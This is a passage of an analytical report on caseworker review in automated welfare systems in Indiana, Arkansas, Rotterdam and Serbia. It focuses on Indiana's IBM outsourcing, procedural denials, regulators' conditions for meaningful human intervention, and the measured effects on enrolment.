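# Caseworker review in automated welfare systems: Indiana, Arkansas, Rotterdam and Serbia

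## What a caseworker's review is supposed to do

Means-tested benefits are payments or services that a government provides to people whose income and property fall below a set limit. They include cash assistance, food aid, medical cover and, in some places, paid help at home for people with disabilities. Traditionally, a caseworker established whether each applicant qualified. In this report, "caseworker" means the official who handles a person's benefit case, including Serbia's social workers and the nurses who assess people for home care in Arkansas.

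Since the 2000s governments have handed parts of this work to computers, usually with an assurance that people still make the decisions. Indiana, Arkansas, the Dutch city of Rotterdam and Serbia all did so. Their systems are less notorious than Australia's Robodebt, which used automated data-matching to claim debts from welfare recipients, or the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. But the four used computers in quite different parts of the process, and so left caseworkers with different work.

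### From application to renewal

A case begins with an application, in which a person states who lives in the household, what they earn and what they own. The office then gathers evidence, including payslips, bank statements, medical records and whatever it can find in other agencies' databases. Many programmes also require an interview. The caseworker then makes the eligibility determination, deciding whether the person qualifies and for how much. The applicant receives a notice of the result, with instructions for appealing to someone other than the official who made the decision. Once approved, recipients must report changes in their circumstances and show again at fixed intervals that they qualify.

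Some laws reserve the central steps for public employees. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-stamp program, states must use staff hired under civil-service rules to conduct interviews, determine eligibility and set benefit levels, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture, which oversees it.

A case can fail at almost any of these steps without anyone finding that the person has too much money to qualify. When the office refuses or ends a benefit because of a missing document or a missed interview or deadline, this is called a procedural denial.

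Caseworkers used their judgement at many points, most of them small. They might accept a landlord's letter in place of a lease, telephone about a blank field before refusing the claim, or visit the home. This is called discretion, the legal and practical freedom to judge a case on its own facts. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), an investigation of Serbia's welfare system, describes how scrap dealers there often buy old cars from Roma families and never transfer the title, so official records show destitute people owning several vehicles. Social workers used to know this and could allow for it.

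*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's argument that front-line officials must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each individual, and that doing more of one means doing less of the other. Automation appeals to governments partly because it promises equal treatment, while human review is meant to preserve the discretion to respond to individual cases.

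### Four places for a computer

| Place | Years | System's role | What the system produced | Who decided, officially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 2006–2009 | Organised the paperwork | Electronic case files, tasks and deadlines | State caseworkers |
| Arkansas | From 2016 | Calculated the amount | Hours of home care | State nurses, through their assessments |
| Rotterdam | 2017–2021 | Selected whom to investigate | A risk score for each recipient | Municipal investigators |
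| Serbia | From 2022 | Supplied the facts | Linked records and alerts about them | Social workers |

Organising paperwork is often the most harmless of these roles, but software that does it also determines which cases a caseworker looks at, and when. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes how several states now use such software. In Georgia, it fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a state worker then reviews the case and certifies the household. In Illinois, it passes a periodic report to a worker only if the report is incomplete or shows a change, and processes the rest itself. In Texas, if death records exactly match a recipient who lives alone, the software updates the case and sends the notice of adverse action. Someone wrongly listed as dead would presumably reach a human only by responding to that notice.

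In Arkansas, a nurse took part at the start of every case by completing an assessment instrument, a standard questionnaire about a person's health and abilities. A formula then turned the answers into hours of care. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). If a person only enters data and the system then makes a significant decision, the ICO counts the decision as automated. But it also says that a system may not be making a decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule that humans have already set. A fixed care formula could arguably fit either description.

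Rotterdam's officials had more to do. A model gave welfare recipients a risk score, which ranked them by how likely an investigation was to find an unlawful payment. Investigators then carried out a re-examination, an inquiry into whether a current recipient was still entitled to benefits. They could clear the person but did not choose whom to examine, and an investigation is a burden even for people who are cleared. How the law should treat this is unsettled in the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority addressed the question in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on selection tools for tax returns and benefit applications. A later government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, discusses that advice alongside the EU Court of Justice's Schufa judgment. The court held that a decision that depends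 mainly on a computed probability is an automated decision even if a human takes the final step. In Rotterdam, the choice of whom to re-examine clearly depended mainly on the score, but it is much harder to say whether the outcome did.

Serbia's Social Card registry gathers data on applicants and recipients from various government databases and sends a social worker a notification when the data have changed or conflict with the eligibility rules. It does not score people or calculate their care, and Amnesty International acknowledges that it does not itself decide eligibility. But a social worker has little left to decide when required to apply an asset limit to two cars that no longer exist.

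### Five conditions for a real review

European law gives governments and companies a strong reason to put a human somewhere in the process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In October 2026 the EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reported that the Dutch authority had fined Uber almost €825 million for suspending drivers' accounts by fully automated means. Uber is appealing the fine.

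An organisation cannot escape the article by adding a person who signs whatever appears on the screen. EU guidelines from 2018, quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require meaningful oversight, but they leave "meaningful" rather open. Green surveyed 41 laws and guidance documents from around the world and found that seven required meaningful human input and none defined it precisely. Regulators have since given much more detail. Their guidance and Green's critique point to five conditions: the reviewer sees evidence beyond the system's output, has authority to change that output, has time to do so, suffers no penalty for disagreeing, and does change some outcomes.

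A human check that exists on paper but rarely can, or rarely does, change what the system produced is a nominal review.

A reviewer who sees only what the computer saw can check little beyond its arithmetic. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider further information. In its examples, a human would immediately spot a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look suspicious, and could ask about an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. The paper also describes a civil servant who once discussed a family's finances in their home, whereas both sides now depend on an online form.

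**Authority.** The ICO expects the reviewer to have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adds that the reviewer's task description should state explicitly that an override is possible. An override is a caseworker's decision that differs from what the system recommended, calculated or recorded. The definition includes what the system recorded because a social worker in Serbia might need to reject a database entry.

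**Time.** The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. The ICO's standard is demanding for an office that bought software to save staff time. A person must review every decision before it takes effect, because spot checks leave some people with no review.

Caseworkers need to be able to override an algorithm without penalty, and formal authority to do so is not always enough. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could change the category. But according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or banned overrides. Pressure can also be implicit. In experiments the EDPS describes,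 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

**Reviews should change some outcomes.** The first four conditions concern what a reviewer is able to do, but checking this one requires records of what reviewers did, which is why the EDPS wants organisations to log and analyse every override. If reviewers handle thousands of cases and change none, the review is probably a formality, because few benefit systems are accurate enough to need no corrections.

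Most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They reject good advice and accept bad advice, and their changes often make decisions worse. American judges, for instance, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. A high number of overrides therefore doesn't prove that a review protects anyone. Green concludes that an agency should have to show that both the algorithm and the human check work, and win public approval, before it uses either.

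His argument is strongest against predictive models, where the caseworker is trying to improve on a forecast. It is weaker when a case file wrongly lists a document as missing or a register still lists a scrapped car, because the caseworker only needs to find out what is true. The five conditions are therefore best read as a minimum, since a review that fails them can hardly protect anyone and meeting them may not be enough.

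They also came later than most of the systems they help to judge. Indiana signed its contract in 2006, and neither American state was subject to the GDPR. The guidance is still unsettled. The Dutch authority published its final version in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In November 2026, according to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still listed its own guidance as forthcoming.

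### Three kinds of rubber-stamping

Critics use "rubber-stamping" for at least three situations, and the cure for one does nothing for the others.

Sometimes a caseworker could disagree with the system but doesn't. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Experience offers limited protection. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced readers. Training helps somewhat, though Green points to research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. He sees more promise in having people record a preliminary decision before they see the computer's.

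In other offices, caseworkers disagree with the system but a rule or a manager forbids them to act on it, as with the Polish bans on overrides. Training in critical thinking would not have helped those advisers, who needed different instructions from their superiors.

Sometimes the software doesn't let the caseworker depart from the result. The screen may have no field for a different number of hours, or the caseworker may be unable to correct a record that another agency owns. Even if a manager sincerely tells staff to use their judgement, they can't act on it until someone rebuilds the tool or creates a way to bypass it.

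Recipients in Serbia told Amnesty International that social workers blamed "the new system" and insisted they could not contradict it. Amnesty raises automation bias as a possible explanation, with a question mark in its heading. It is right to be cautious, because a social worker who says this may be deferring to the computer, obeying an instruction or describing the software accurately, and all three look the same to the applicant.

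### The human baseline

Benefit offices did not necessarily work well before automation. A caseworker with the discretion to overlook a scrapped car can also use it to refuse a family she dislikes. Green has doubts about algorithms, but he takes seriously the worry that discretion allows biased or arbitrary treatment, and cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise warns that human decisions are not always better or more transparent. Amnesty International, a severe critic of the Serbian registry, acknowledges that the registry somewhat eased the burden on applicants, who previously had to collect a vast number of documents themselves.

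A wrongful refusal by an automated system does not show that the old office would have got the case right. Judging that requires a baseline, and the right one depends on the system's job. For Indiana, one would compare the rates of mistaken denials before and after the change. For Arkansas, one would ask whether two nurses who met the same person would have awarded the same hours. For Rotterdam, one would compare the people the model picked with people the city picked at random or on an official's hunch. For Serbia, one would compare the registry's errors with those social workers made when they relied on paper.

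## Indiana: dividing each case between a contractor's staff and state workers

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America, and in December 2006 he signed a ten-year contract for an IBM-led group of companies to take over most of its daily work. The system handled food stamps, Medicaid (public health coverage for people with low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. About 1.1 million people, or one Indiana resident in six, relied on it.

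The project automated the flow of work with software that scheduled interviews, stored scanned documents, assigned tasks to staff and tracked fixed deadlines. The software used no predictive model and did not estimate whether anyone was honest or likely to qualify. The state's old computer system still calculated benefits.

### The state's reasons

Zach Main ran the division of Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) that dealt with these programmes. He joined in 2005 and toured its 107 offices. In Government Technology's *Integration and Outsourcing Simplify Social Services in Indiana*, he said he had found about 2,000 caseworkers, each with their own way of working. Each client had one caseworker, who kept the paper file. If that caseworker was off sick, the client could not get help, and if the client moved house, the office had to post the file to another office. Clients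 had a harder time getting into a programme if their caseworker knew little about it. People often had to make more than one trip, and services could take two weeks to start.

Main also said the agency wrongly decided who qualified for food stamps, or how much they should get, 12 percent of the time. He put the error rate for Medicaid nursing-home care at 36 percent. Those errors usually favoured people who did not qualify, and one such error could cost the state about $3,000 a month for the rest of the resident's life. More than 20 employees had faced arrest for fraud, with an average theft of roughly $50,000.

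Daniels cited a report with similar findings. According to a summary on the political blog Advance Indiana (2006), the report found errors in 35 percent of the long-term-care applications the agency had approved, and a backlog of disability cases that had passed the 90-day limit. It also found that Indiana's welfare caseload had shrunk by only 6 percent in a decade, compared with an average of 58 percent in other states.

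Main did not think the agency could fix this itself. Changing one employee's duties could lead to an 18-month appeal, and an internal overhaul would have needed more than $100 million in extra funding. Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom, in *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (2006), estimated that the IBM plan would cost $1.6 billion over ten years, including the state's own share, compared with $2.1 billion for modernising in-house.

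Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who has written at length about the project, disputes that the system was failing. In The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* she points out that Indiana ranked 16th among the states in getting food stamps to eligible people and, by its own statistics, misspent only 5.3 percent of food-stamp money in 2005. That figure and Main's 12 percent could both be right, because his is a share of decisions, hers is a share of dollars, and many mistakes involve small amounts.

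Twenty thefts of $50,000 each come to about $1 million, less than a thousandth of the value of the contract the state was about to sign for the programme. Arrests do not account for undetected fraud, however. A falling caseload is not evidence of accuracy, because an office can shrink its caseload by refusing people who qualify.

Main's complaint about inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Two families in the same circumstances shouldn't get different answers because they live in different counties, and a caseworker who controls a file from beginning to end can hide fraud in it fairly easily. But his figure of 2,000 ways of working seems to be just the number of caseworkers, not a count based on comparing their practices.

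### The contract and the staff

Sources give different prices for the agreement. The governor's office announced $1.16 billion, Justice David (2016), in *State v. International Business Machines Corp*, put it at $1.3 billion, and Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can't collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules* gives $1.37 billion. Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), a Dallas outsourcing company, was a main subcontractor. FSSA's head, Mitch Roob, had been a vice-president at ACS before joining the state, as Indiana Daily Student noted in *Plan pays contractors $1.16 billion to IBM to upgrade state's welfare process* (2006).

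On 19 March 2007, more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 state employees who did eligibility work became employees of ACS. Texas had lost many of its experienced caseworkers during a similar project, and it cancelled its contract a week before Indiana's transfer. To avoid the same loss, Indiana made the contractor offer the state employees jobs for at least two years at the same pay. Many of the contractor's new staff had therefore been caseworkers for years, but their work changed. "It's not the same job they were doing," their union representative, Dave Warrick, said in the Indiana Daily Student article *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch*. He expected many of them to leave.

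The rest stayed on the public payroll because federal law allows only civil-service employees, or "merit" staff, to authorise food stamps. Civil-service rules tie hiring to qualifications and give employees some protection from political pressure, and a public employee has no stake in a contractor's profits. The Indiana Department of Administration's *Request for Proposal 6-58* therefore required that a merit employee remain responsible for the final eligibility determination. The resulting contract also left state employees in charge of decisions on cash welfare and subsidised child care. When Governor Mitch Daniels signed it, his office promised in *Governor signs contract to modernize state eligibility system* (2006) that state employees would make every final determination.

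His chief of staff, Earl Goode, expected these employees to benefit because less "paper-pushing" would give them time to help people into work. But there were only about 700 of them for 1.1 million recipients, or nearly 1,600 per employee, though members of a household often share a case. Days before the transfer, the regional administrator of USDA's Food and Nutrition Service told FSSA to plan for the possibility that it had too few merit staff. FSSA replied that it had such a plan.

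Federal officials had otherwise accepted the design. Three agencies approved the proposed contract after spending about two months on it, according to *Federal agencies give go-ahead to eligibility modernization proposal* (Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom, 2006).

### One application, step by step

The new process began in twelve north-central counties on 29 October 2007 and reached 59 of the state's 92 counties by May 2008. Two court opinions and the invitation to bidders describe it in detail.

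Applicants could start online, by telephone or at a county office. The call centre was open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and an automated voice system handled 40 percent of the calls. People without a computer often went to a library. In Muncie, the largest city in the first group of counties, the library's director told Eubanks that desperate people stood in lines and that volunteers had to read questions on mental health aloud and type in the answers.

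Next, the agency's computer scheduled an interview, usually by telephone, and the agency sent the client a notice. If the client missed the interview, food stamps stopped. For Medicaid and TANF, the agency sent a notice of adverse action. A client who did not reschedule in time became ineligible.

After the interview, the client received Form 2032, a checklist of the proof still missing. According to Justice Dickson (2012), in *Perdue v. Gargano*, the form had boxes for categories such as identity or bank accounts, with examples of acceptable documents, and some interviewers added notes in the margin. It also gave the interviewer's name and contact details. The bid documents set the deadline for providing the proof at ten days after the interview or 30 days after the application, whichever was later.

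The client then faxed or posted the papers. In the Muncie area, they went to a processing centre in Marion, 40 miles away, where staff scanned each page and attached it to an electronic case file using a barcode, case number or Social Security number. A new document or reported change became a task in a computerised queue, and the next available worker took it. Brian Whitfield, IBM's vice-president for state and local government, presented this as an advantage because an office with spare staff could help one with a backlog anywhere in the state.

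When the file was ready, or the deadline had passed, the contractor's staff recommended an outcome. A state employee then approved or denied the case, and the client received a letter.

Indiana's bid documents list more than a hundred local office activities and specify who was to perform or approve each one. The table below shows part of this plan, which dates from early 2006. The state later negotiated a smaller role for the contractor, so the working arrangement may have differed in places.

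| Activity | Contractor | State |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct the interview | Performs | No role listed |
| Collect documents and enter the data | Performs | No role listed |
| Help the client obtain proof | Performs | No role listed |
| Deny an application after a missed interview | Performs | Approves |
| Override the computer's benefit calculation | Performs | Approves |
| Recommend an outcome | Performs | Approves |
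| Approve or deny the case | No role listed | Performs |
| Prepare and present the agency's side in an appeal | Performs | No role listed |

The plan suggests how the state saw casework in 2006. It lists "Make Judgment Calls" among administrative chores, between testifying in court and answering voicemail, and the state gave the contractor every task on the list.

Accounts differ on who interviewed applicants once the system was running. Eubanks describes private call-centre employees conducting the interviews, but Dickson refers to an FSSA caseworker. This matters because the interview was usually the agency's only conversation with the applicant, and USDA's current rules reserve interviews for merit staff.

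If the work followed the bid documents, the contractor's staff chose what to ask for, judged whether the answers were good enough and proposed a result before a state employee decided anything. That would have gone beyond collecting documents, which Main said in 2007 was all that Indiana was outsourcing.

### "Failure to cooperate"

Every refusal had a three-digit reason code, which the computer turned into a stock phrase. Code 309 stood for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", 315 for failure to cooperate in verifying income, and 484 for failure to cooperate in verifying the value of property. The letter contained the phrase but no information about which document was missing.

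These were procedural denials, which the old offices could also issue. But the agency could now lose a document in far more ways, and applicants had no specific person to ask about it. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation whose Indiana branch later sued the agency, reported that applicants sometimes had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents, and that FSSA rejected an application if even one was missing. Economist Derek Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* also describes a zero-tolerance policy for errors.

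Judge Bailey (2010), in *Perdue v. Murphy*, cites an estimate that 1.2 percent of all documents remained "un-indexed", meaning that nobody had attached them to a case. Even a rate this low matters when one missing page is enough for a refusal, because the risk grows with the number of documents an applicant sends. If each document had an independent 1.2 percent chance of remaining un-indexed, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 11 percent for an applicant who sent ten documents and about 26 percent for one who sent 25 (1 − 0.988²⁵ ≈ 0.26).

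The true rates may well have been lower, because pages from one envelope tend to go missing together and staff may have traced some of them in time. But the estimate leaves out faxes that never reached the processing centre, which advocates in Muncie called "the black hole in Marion", and pages that staff attached to the wrong person's file.

The ACLU's lawyers listed other ways a cooperative person could get the same letter. The agency might have asked for something it had no right to demand, rejected a document that proved the point as well as the one on the list, or forgotten to ask for a required document. In each case the computer printed the same phrase, which blamed the applicant.

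Federal food-stamp rules distinguish between failing and refusing to cooperate. Someone who misses an interview has failed to cooperate. To count as refusing, a person must be able to do what the agency asks and clearly show that they won't. Indiana's codes recorded only failures, and one issue in the ACLU's lawsuit was whether a failure was enough for a denial.

The people who received these letters had often tried hard to comply. One mother of two lost her food stamps and her children's health cover because her tax return lacked one attachment, according to a 2008 press report quoted by the Indiana blogger Masson. Eubanks describes a nun who repeatedly tried to reschedule her interview because she was playing the church organ that day. The agency closed her case when she did not call in. An 80-year-old woman lost Medicaid because she did not call the eligibility line while in hospital with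 heart failure. Even people who stayed at home could miss an interview. The agency promised to call within a two-hour window, but Eubanks reports that some calls came hours or days late.

At a public meeting in Muncie in May 2008, Christina King, a diabetic working mother of three, said she had gone seven months without insulin after losing Medicaid and had spent two days in intensive care. Melinda Jones, whose ten-month-old had cancer, was fighting to keep Medicaid and food stamps and borrowing from relatives to feed the child.

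These stories come from recipients and from campaigners who chose striking ones, so they can't establish how common such mistakes were, but they do show that the rules left little room for an ordinary excuse. IBM later blamed the project's troubles on events outside its control, including the recession and the 2008 floods. But the floods came in June, after the Muncie meeting and more than two months after the ACLU went to court.

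Eubanks also blames the managers' targets, which rewarded fast decisions. A refusal cleared a file from the backlog just as well as an approval did. In 2006 the state had proposed that the contractor, IBM, pay part of the cost of appeals if its work proved faulty. But according to Eubanks, the state had to pay for the hearings, so IBM had less reason to worry about wrongful refusals.

She also asks whether the loss of benefits was intended. The contract made IBM responsible for helping to move people off welfare and into work. But the state also kept an office in every county and guaranteed jobs to experienced staff, which would be odd if it only wanted to drive people away. A simpler explanation is that the state worried mainly about paying people who didn't qualify, and built a process that was bad at detecting wrongful denials.

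### Sheila Perdue's renewal

The best-documented case is that of Sheila Perdue, who became the lead plaintiff in the ACLU's lawsuit. She lived in Madison County and had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years. She had severe nerve damage in both ears, emphysema, migraines, depression and bipolar disorder. She had trouble hearing, reading and following what people told her.

In December 2007 FSSA told her that it was time to renew her benefits and that she would be interviewed by telephone. She took the call on time but had trouble hearing the questions. She asked to meet in person, and the interviewer said she couldn't. A year earlier the governor's office had promised that the telephone and internet would "supplement, not replace" personal meetings with a caseworker.

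Perdue had understood that she needed to send documents. She gathered them and went to an FSSA help centre in Anderson, where she asked for help with the forms. The staff refused, so she filled in the forms as best she could and handed them in.

In January 2008 the agency wrote to tell her that it was denying her food stamps because she had not returned a signed renewal form and had received new or increased unearned income. It also ended her Medicaid, for failing to cooperate in establishing eligibility and verifying income. Nobody from the agency had contacted her to explain what was missing. She did not know what she had done wrong, and she did not appeal.

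One of the four reasons, income, concerned her finances, so she might have lost some benefits under any system, but the letter did not give her enough information to find out. The other three concerned paperwork, and a caseworker who knew her could probably have settled them in a short meeting. The state argued in court that she had not proved her disability or her right to the benefits, but it gave no different account of the interview or of her visit to the help centre.

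At least four people had a chance to notice the problem. The interviewer knew she couldn't hear, and the staff in Anderson knew she couldn't manage the forms. Whoever processed her papers would have seen that a signature was missing. A state employee then had to authorise the result. The court opinions do not mention what that employee saw or whether the file contained any note about her hearing.

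### Nobody's case

Before the change, a client like Perdue would have had one caseworker, who did the interviews, processed changes and answered questions with the paper file on hand. The new system gave more people access to her records. Main said that whoever answered the telephone could open a client's case and help, and this did suit clients with simple questions. Whitfield, of IBM, also expected fraud to fall because several people would handle each case.

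But none of those people was responsible for a case from start to finish. Eubanks reports that caseworkers were now responsible for tasks instead of families, and that no single worker saw the whole case. "We became slaves to the task system," said Fred Gilbert, who had worked with refugee families in Fort Wayne for more than 30 years. He thought the rules were so complicated that a caseworker's job was to help people through them.

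A shared file could have made up for some of this. The bid documents required staff to record comments on each case, and the next worker might have learned from a good comment that Perdue needed to meet someone in person. That would have helped only if the worker had the time and authority to act on it. According to Eubanks, eligibility workers were no longer allowed to act independently to help a client complete the proof. She does not make clear whether this restriction covered the remaining state employees as well as the contractor's staff.

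She acknowledges that caseworkers' old discretion did harm. Until the 1960s, white caseworkers in the United States used vague rules about "suitable homes" to keep Black families off welfare. A queue that gives each task to whoever is free makes it harder for one worker's prejudice to shape a whole case. But it also makes workers unlikely to notice that a client who keeps missing deadlines is ill.

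### What the state employee signed

Officially, the state employee's decision was the safeguard. Surprisingly little evidence exists about how it worked.

These employees could presumably open the electronic file, because the system was built to make it available to everyone. They would have found the contractor's recommendation, the data and the scanned documents, but not a page still waiting to be indexed in Marion. Bailey writes that at a hearing in the ACLU's case, the agency could not explain why a caseworker would be unable to identify the missing document. So someone handling the case probably knew which page was missing, even though the letter did not name it.

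State employees also had the legal authority to decide each case. The bid documents provided for manual overrides of the computer's calculation, which the contractor would enter and the state would approve. It is unknown how often state employees used that authority or rejected a recommendation. Neither the two Perdue opinions nor the press reports from the period give a count.

The clearest figure for the state workers' workload comes from *Miller v. FSSA*, a later employment dispute before the State Employees' Appeals Commission. James Miller was a State Eligibility Consultant, the official who makes the final determination. FSSA expected its consultants to process about 200 randomly assigned case files a week. In a 40-hour week, that is twelve minutes per file, and the consultants also had to conduct interviews. Miller usually processed between 120 and 160 files a week, and FSSA dismissed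 him in March 2012.

The target belongs to the "hybrid" system that reached Miller's region in 2011, after Daniels had cancelled the IBM contract, so the pace in 2008 may have been different. The complaints against Miller were about errors as well as speed. His supervisor had reviewed a sample of his cases and found repeated mistakes, some of which had caused eligible people to lose their benefits or receive them late, so FSSA was checking the quality of decisions to some extent. Still, under this target, a consultant who spent an hour looking for one family's lost document would have fallen about five files behind.

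This isn't enough to establish that the sign-off was a nominal review. Even if it was, automation bias may not have been the cause. When a document was missing from the file and the deadline had passed, the contractor's recommendation to refuse was correct under the rules. An official who read the whole file and judged it independently would have reached the same answer. To catch the mistake, the official had to doubt that the file was complete and telephone the applicant or search for the missing document, work that the plan had given to the contractor.

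Indiana still divides cases this way, though state employees now have more contact with applicants. The first duty listed in the State of Indiana's job notice *State Eligibility Consultant*, which was online in August 2026, is to review all recommendations from contract staff. Another is to conduct full interviews with applicants for food stamps, TANF and Medicaid.

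## Indiana: measured effects, court rulings and the return of paperwork terminations

The system's effect on enrolment is far better documented than the state employees' sign-off, because the state stopped the rollout partway, leaving 33 of its 92 counties on the old process.

### A natural experiment

In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used those counties to estimate what would have happened without IBM. After the first twelve counties, mostly rural, another 27 switched in March 2008 and 20 more in May, including those containing the cities of Fort Wayne and Evansville. The state had put off switching the most populous counties because it expected the change to be harder there, so Indianapolis, South Bend and the north-west never switched.

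The counties that switched were poorer, more rural and whiter than the rest, so simply comparing enrolment in the two groups would be misleading. The two economists instead compared how enrolment changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their main equation is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

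"Automated" is 1 for a county that has switched and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as poverty, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all the counties at once. β is then roughly the percentage change in enrolment due to the new system.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Their food-stamp enrolment had done so for the previous 18 years, through more than one recession. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, Marion (Indianapolis) and Lake (near Chicago), because they were too different from the others. For their data, the economists linked state records on nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax records.

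The table shows enrolment in the automated counties relative to the comparison counties.

| Programme | After one year | Average over three years | Average over six years | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | −15% | −10.1% | −7.4% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | −13.2% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2.7% | −2% |

Food stamp enrolment fell slightly in the counties that switched in 2008, while it rose elsewhere as the recession set in. Most of the effect was therefore growth that those counties missed, which their own enrolment figures would not show.

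Food-stamp enrolment began to recover around the time the state and IBM revised their arrangement in 2009. TANF enrolment recovered completely, but this is little evidence of what happened to the families who had lost it. Indiana limits adults to 24 months of TANF, so few of the people receiving it six years later could have been on it when the system started. Medicaid lost the fewest people at first but recovered most slowly.

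The recession and the 2008 floods, which IBM blamed, don't explain these results, though they may well have made its job harder. The comparison counties went through the same recession, with similar trends in unemployment, and the estimates barely changed when Wu and Meyer dropped the 26 counties hit hardest by the floods. They also found essentially no effect on Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle.

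The Medicaid estimate is the least certain. Counties switched in regional blocks, so a local event could have affected a whole block at once. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant. The three-year effects on food stamps and TANF remained significant, but only at the looser 10 percent level.

### New applicants and people renewing

Monthly records show that the number of people joining fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, but the change in departures varied. The chance of leaving in a given month rose by 1.05 percentage points for TANF recipients and 0.74 points for food-stamp recipients, and barely changed for Medicaid recipients. An extra 0.74 points a month would leave roughly 9 percent fewer recipients enrolled after a year, not counting anyone who came back.

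TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income. Food-stamp recipients renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. Each renewal was another chance to miss a call or lose a page. Medicaid recipients may also have had more help, because hospitals and doctors want their patients to have insurance.

TANF recipients were also worse off on average, which could have made it harder for them to cope with the new process. To separate this from the effect of the programmes' renewal procedures, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Among them, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent, food stamp enrolment by 4.2 percent and Medicaid enrolment by almost nothing, so the difference came mostly from the renewal procedures.

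The process also screened out different people at each stage. New food-stamp recipients in the automated counties had earlier incomes 8.9 percent lower than the comparison would predict and a disability rate 6.7 percent higher, so the applicants who failed to get in were mainly better off. But the people leaving food stamps were also poorer than expected, with incomes 7.9 percent lower and a disability rate 5.1 percent higher. The results for TANF and Medicaid were mostly in the same direction but noisier.

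A plausible reason is that people with a decent chance of finding work may give up after half an hour on hold, while people who have relied on benefits for years are more likely to be ill or disabled, and to fail to complete a task even when they badly need to. Sheila Perdue, who had received benefits for several years before losing them at a renewal, fits the second description.

The two effects partly cancel out. The people who remained on food stamps were slightly poorer on average than before, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the system had improved targeting.

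The new system did reduce overpayments. Audits of active food-stamp cases show that they fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Some of the people who lost benefits were therefore probably ineligible, and the state had been right to worry about overpayment. But audits of active cases don't include people whom the state wrongly refused. Wu and Meyer conclude that wrongful refusals rose considerably, mostly among needier people.

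The estimates can't isolate the effect of taking away a family's caseworker, because unanswered calls, lost documents and stricter treatment of mistakes arrived at the same time. Far fewer people might have lost benefits if the call centre had worked and scanning had been kept up to date, even without a caseworker for each family.

### The million denials

Most popular accounts of the project instead cite one million denials, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. This figure comes from Virginia Eubanks, whose versions of it vary. In *Caseworkers vs Computers*, Eubanks (2013) wrote that the state had denied help to more than 700,000 people in the project's first three years. In a later article in The Nation, she wrote that more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, and added the 54 percent increase without giving a source. The publisher's description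 of her book *Automating Inequality* (Eubanks, 2018) refers to a million applications.

The million refusals are most likely a count of applications. All three programmes together served about 1.1 million people, so it would be very surprising if a million different people had been refused. One person could apply for several benefits, and could apply again after each refusal.

One retelling also reverses the direction of the change. Eticas Foundation cites Eubanks's book for a 54 percent decrease in denied applications, which makes no sense given the foundation's own account of a system that cut people off.

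If a million refusals was a 54 percent increase, the old offices had refused about 650,000 applications in the previous three years. The increase was about 350,000, and IBM did not cause all of it. The new process started only in October 2007 and reached counties with 48 percent of the caseload. The recession also brought in more applications, so refusals would have risen even if caseworkers had turned down the same share as before. The total includes people who did not qualify.

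The rate of mistaken refusals before and after the change would be much more useful. Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality* repeats a claim that this rate tripled. The claim is second-hand, but it is compatible with the fall in overpayments, because requiring more proof can easily reduce overpayments while increasing mistaken refusals.

### The cancellation and the hybrid system

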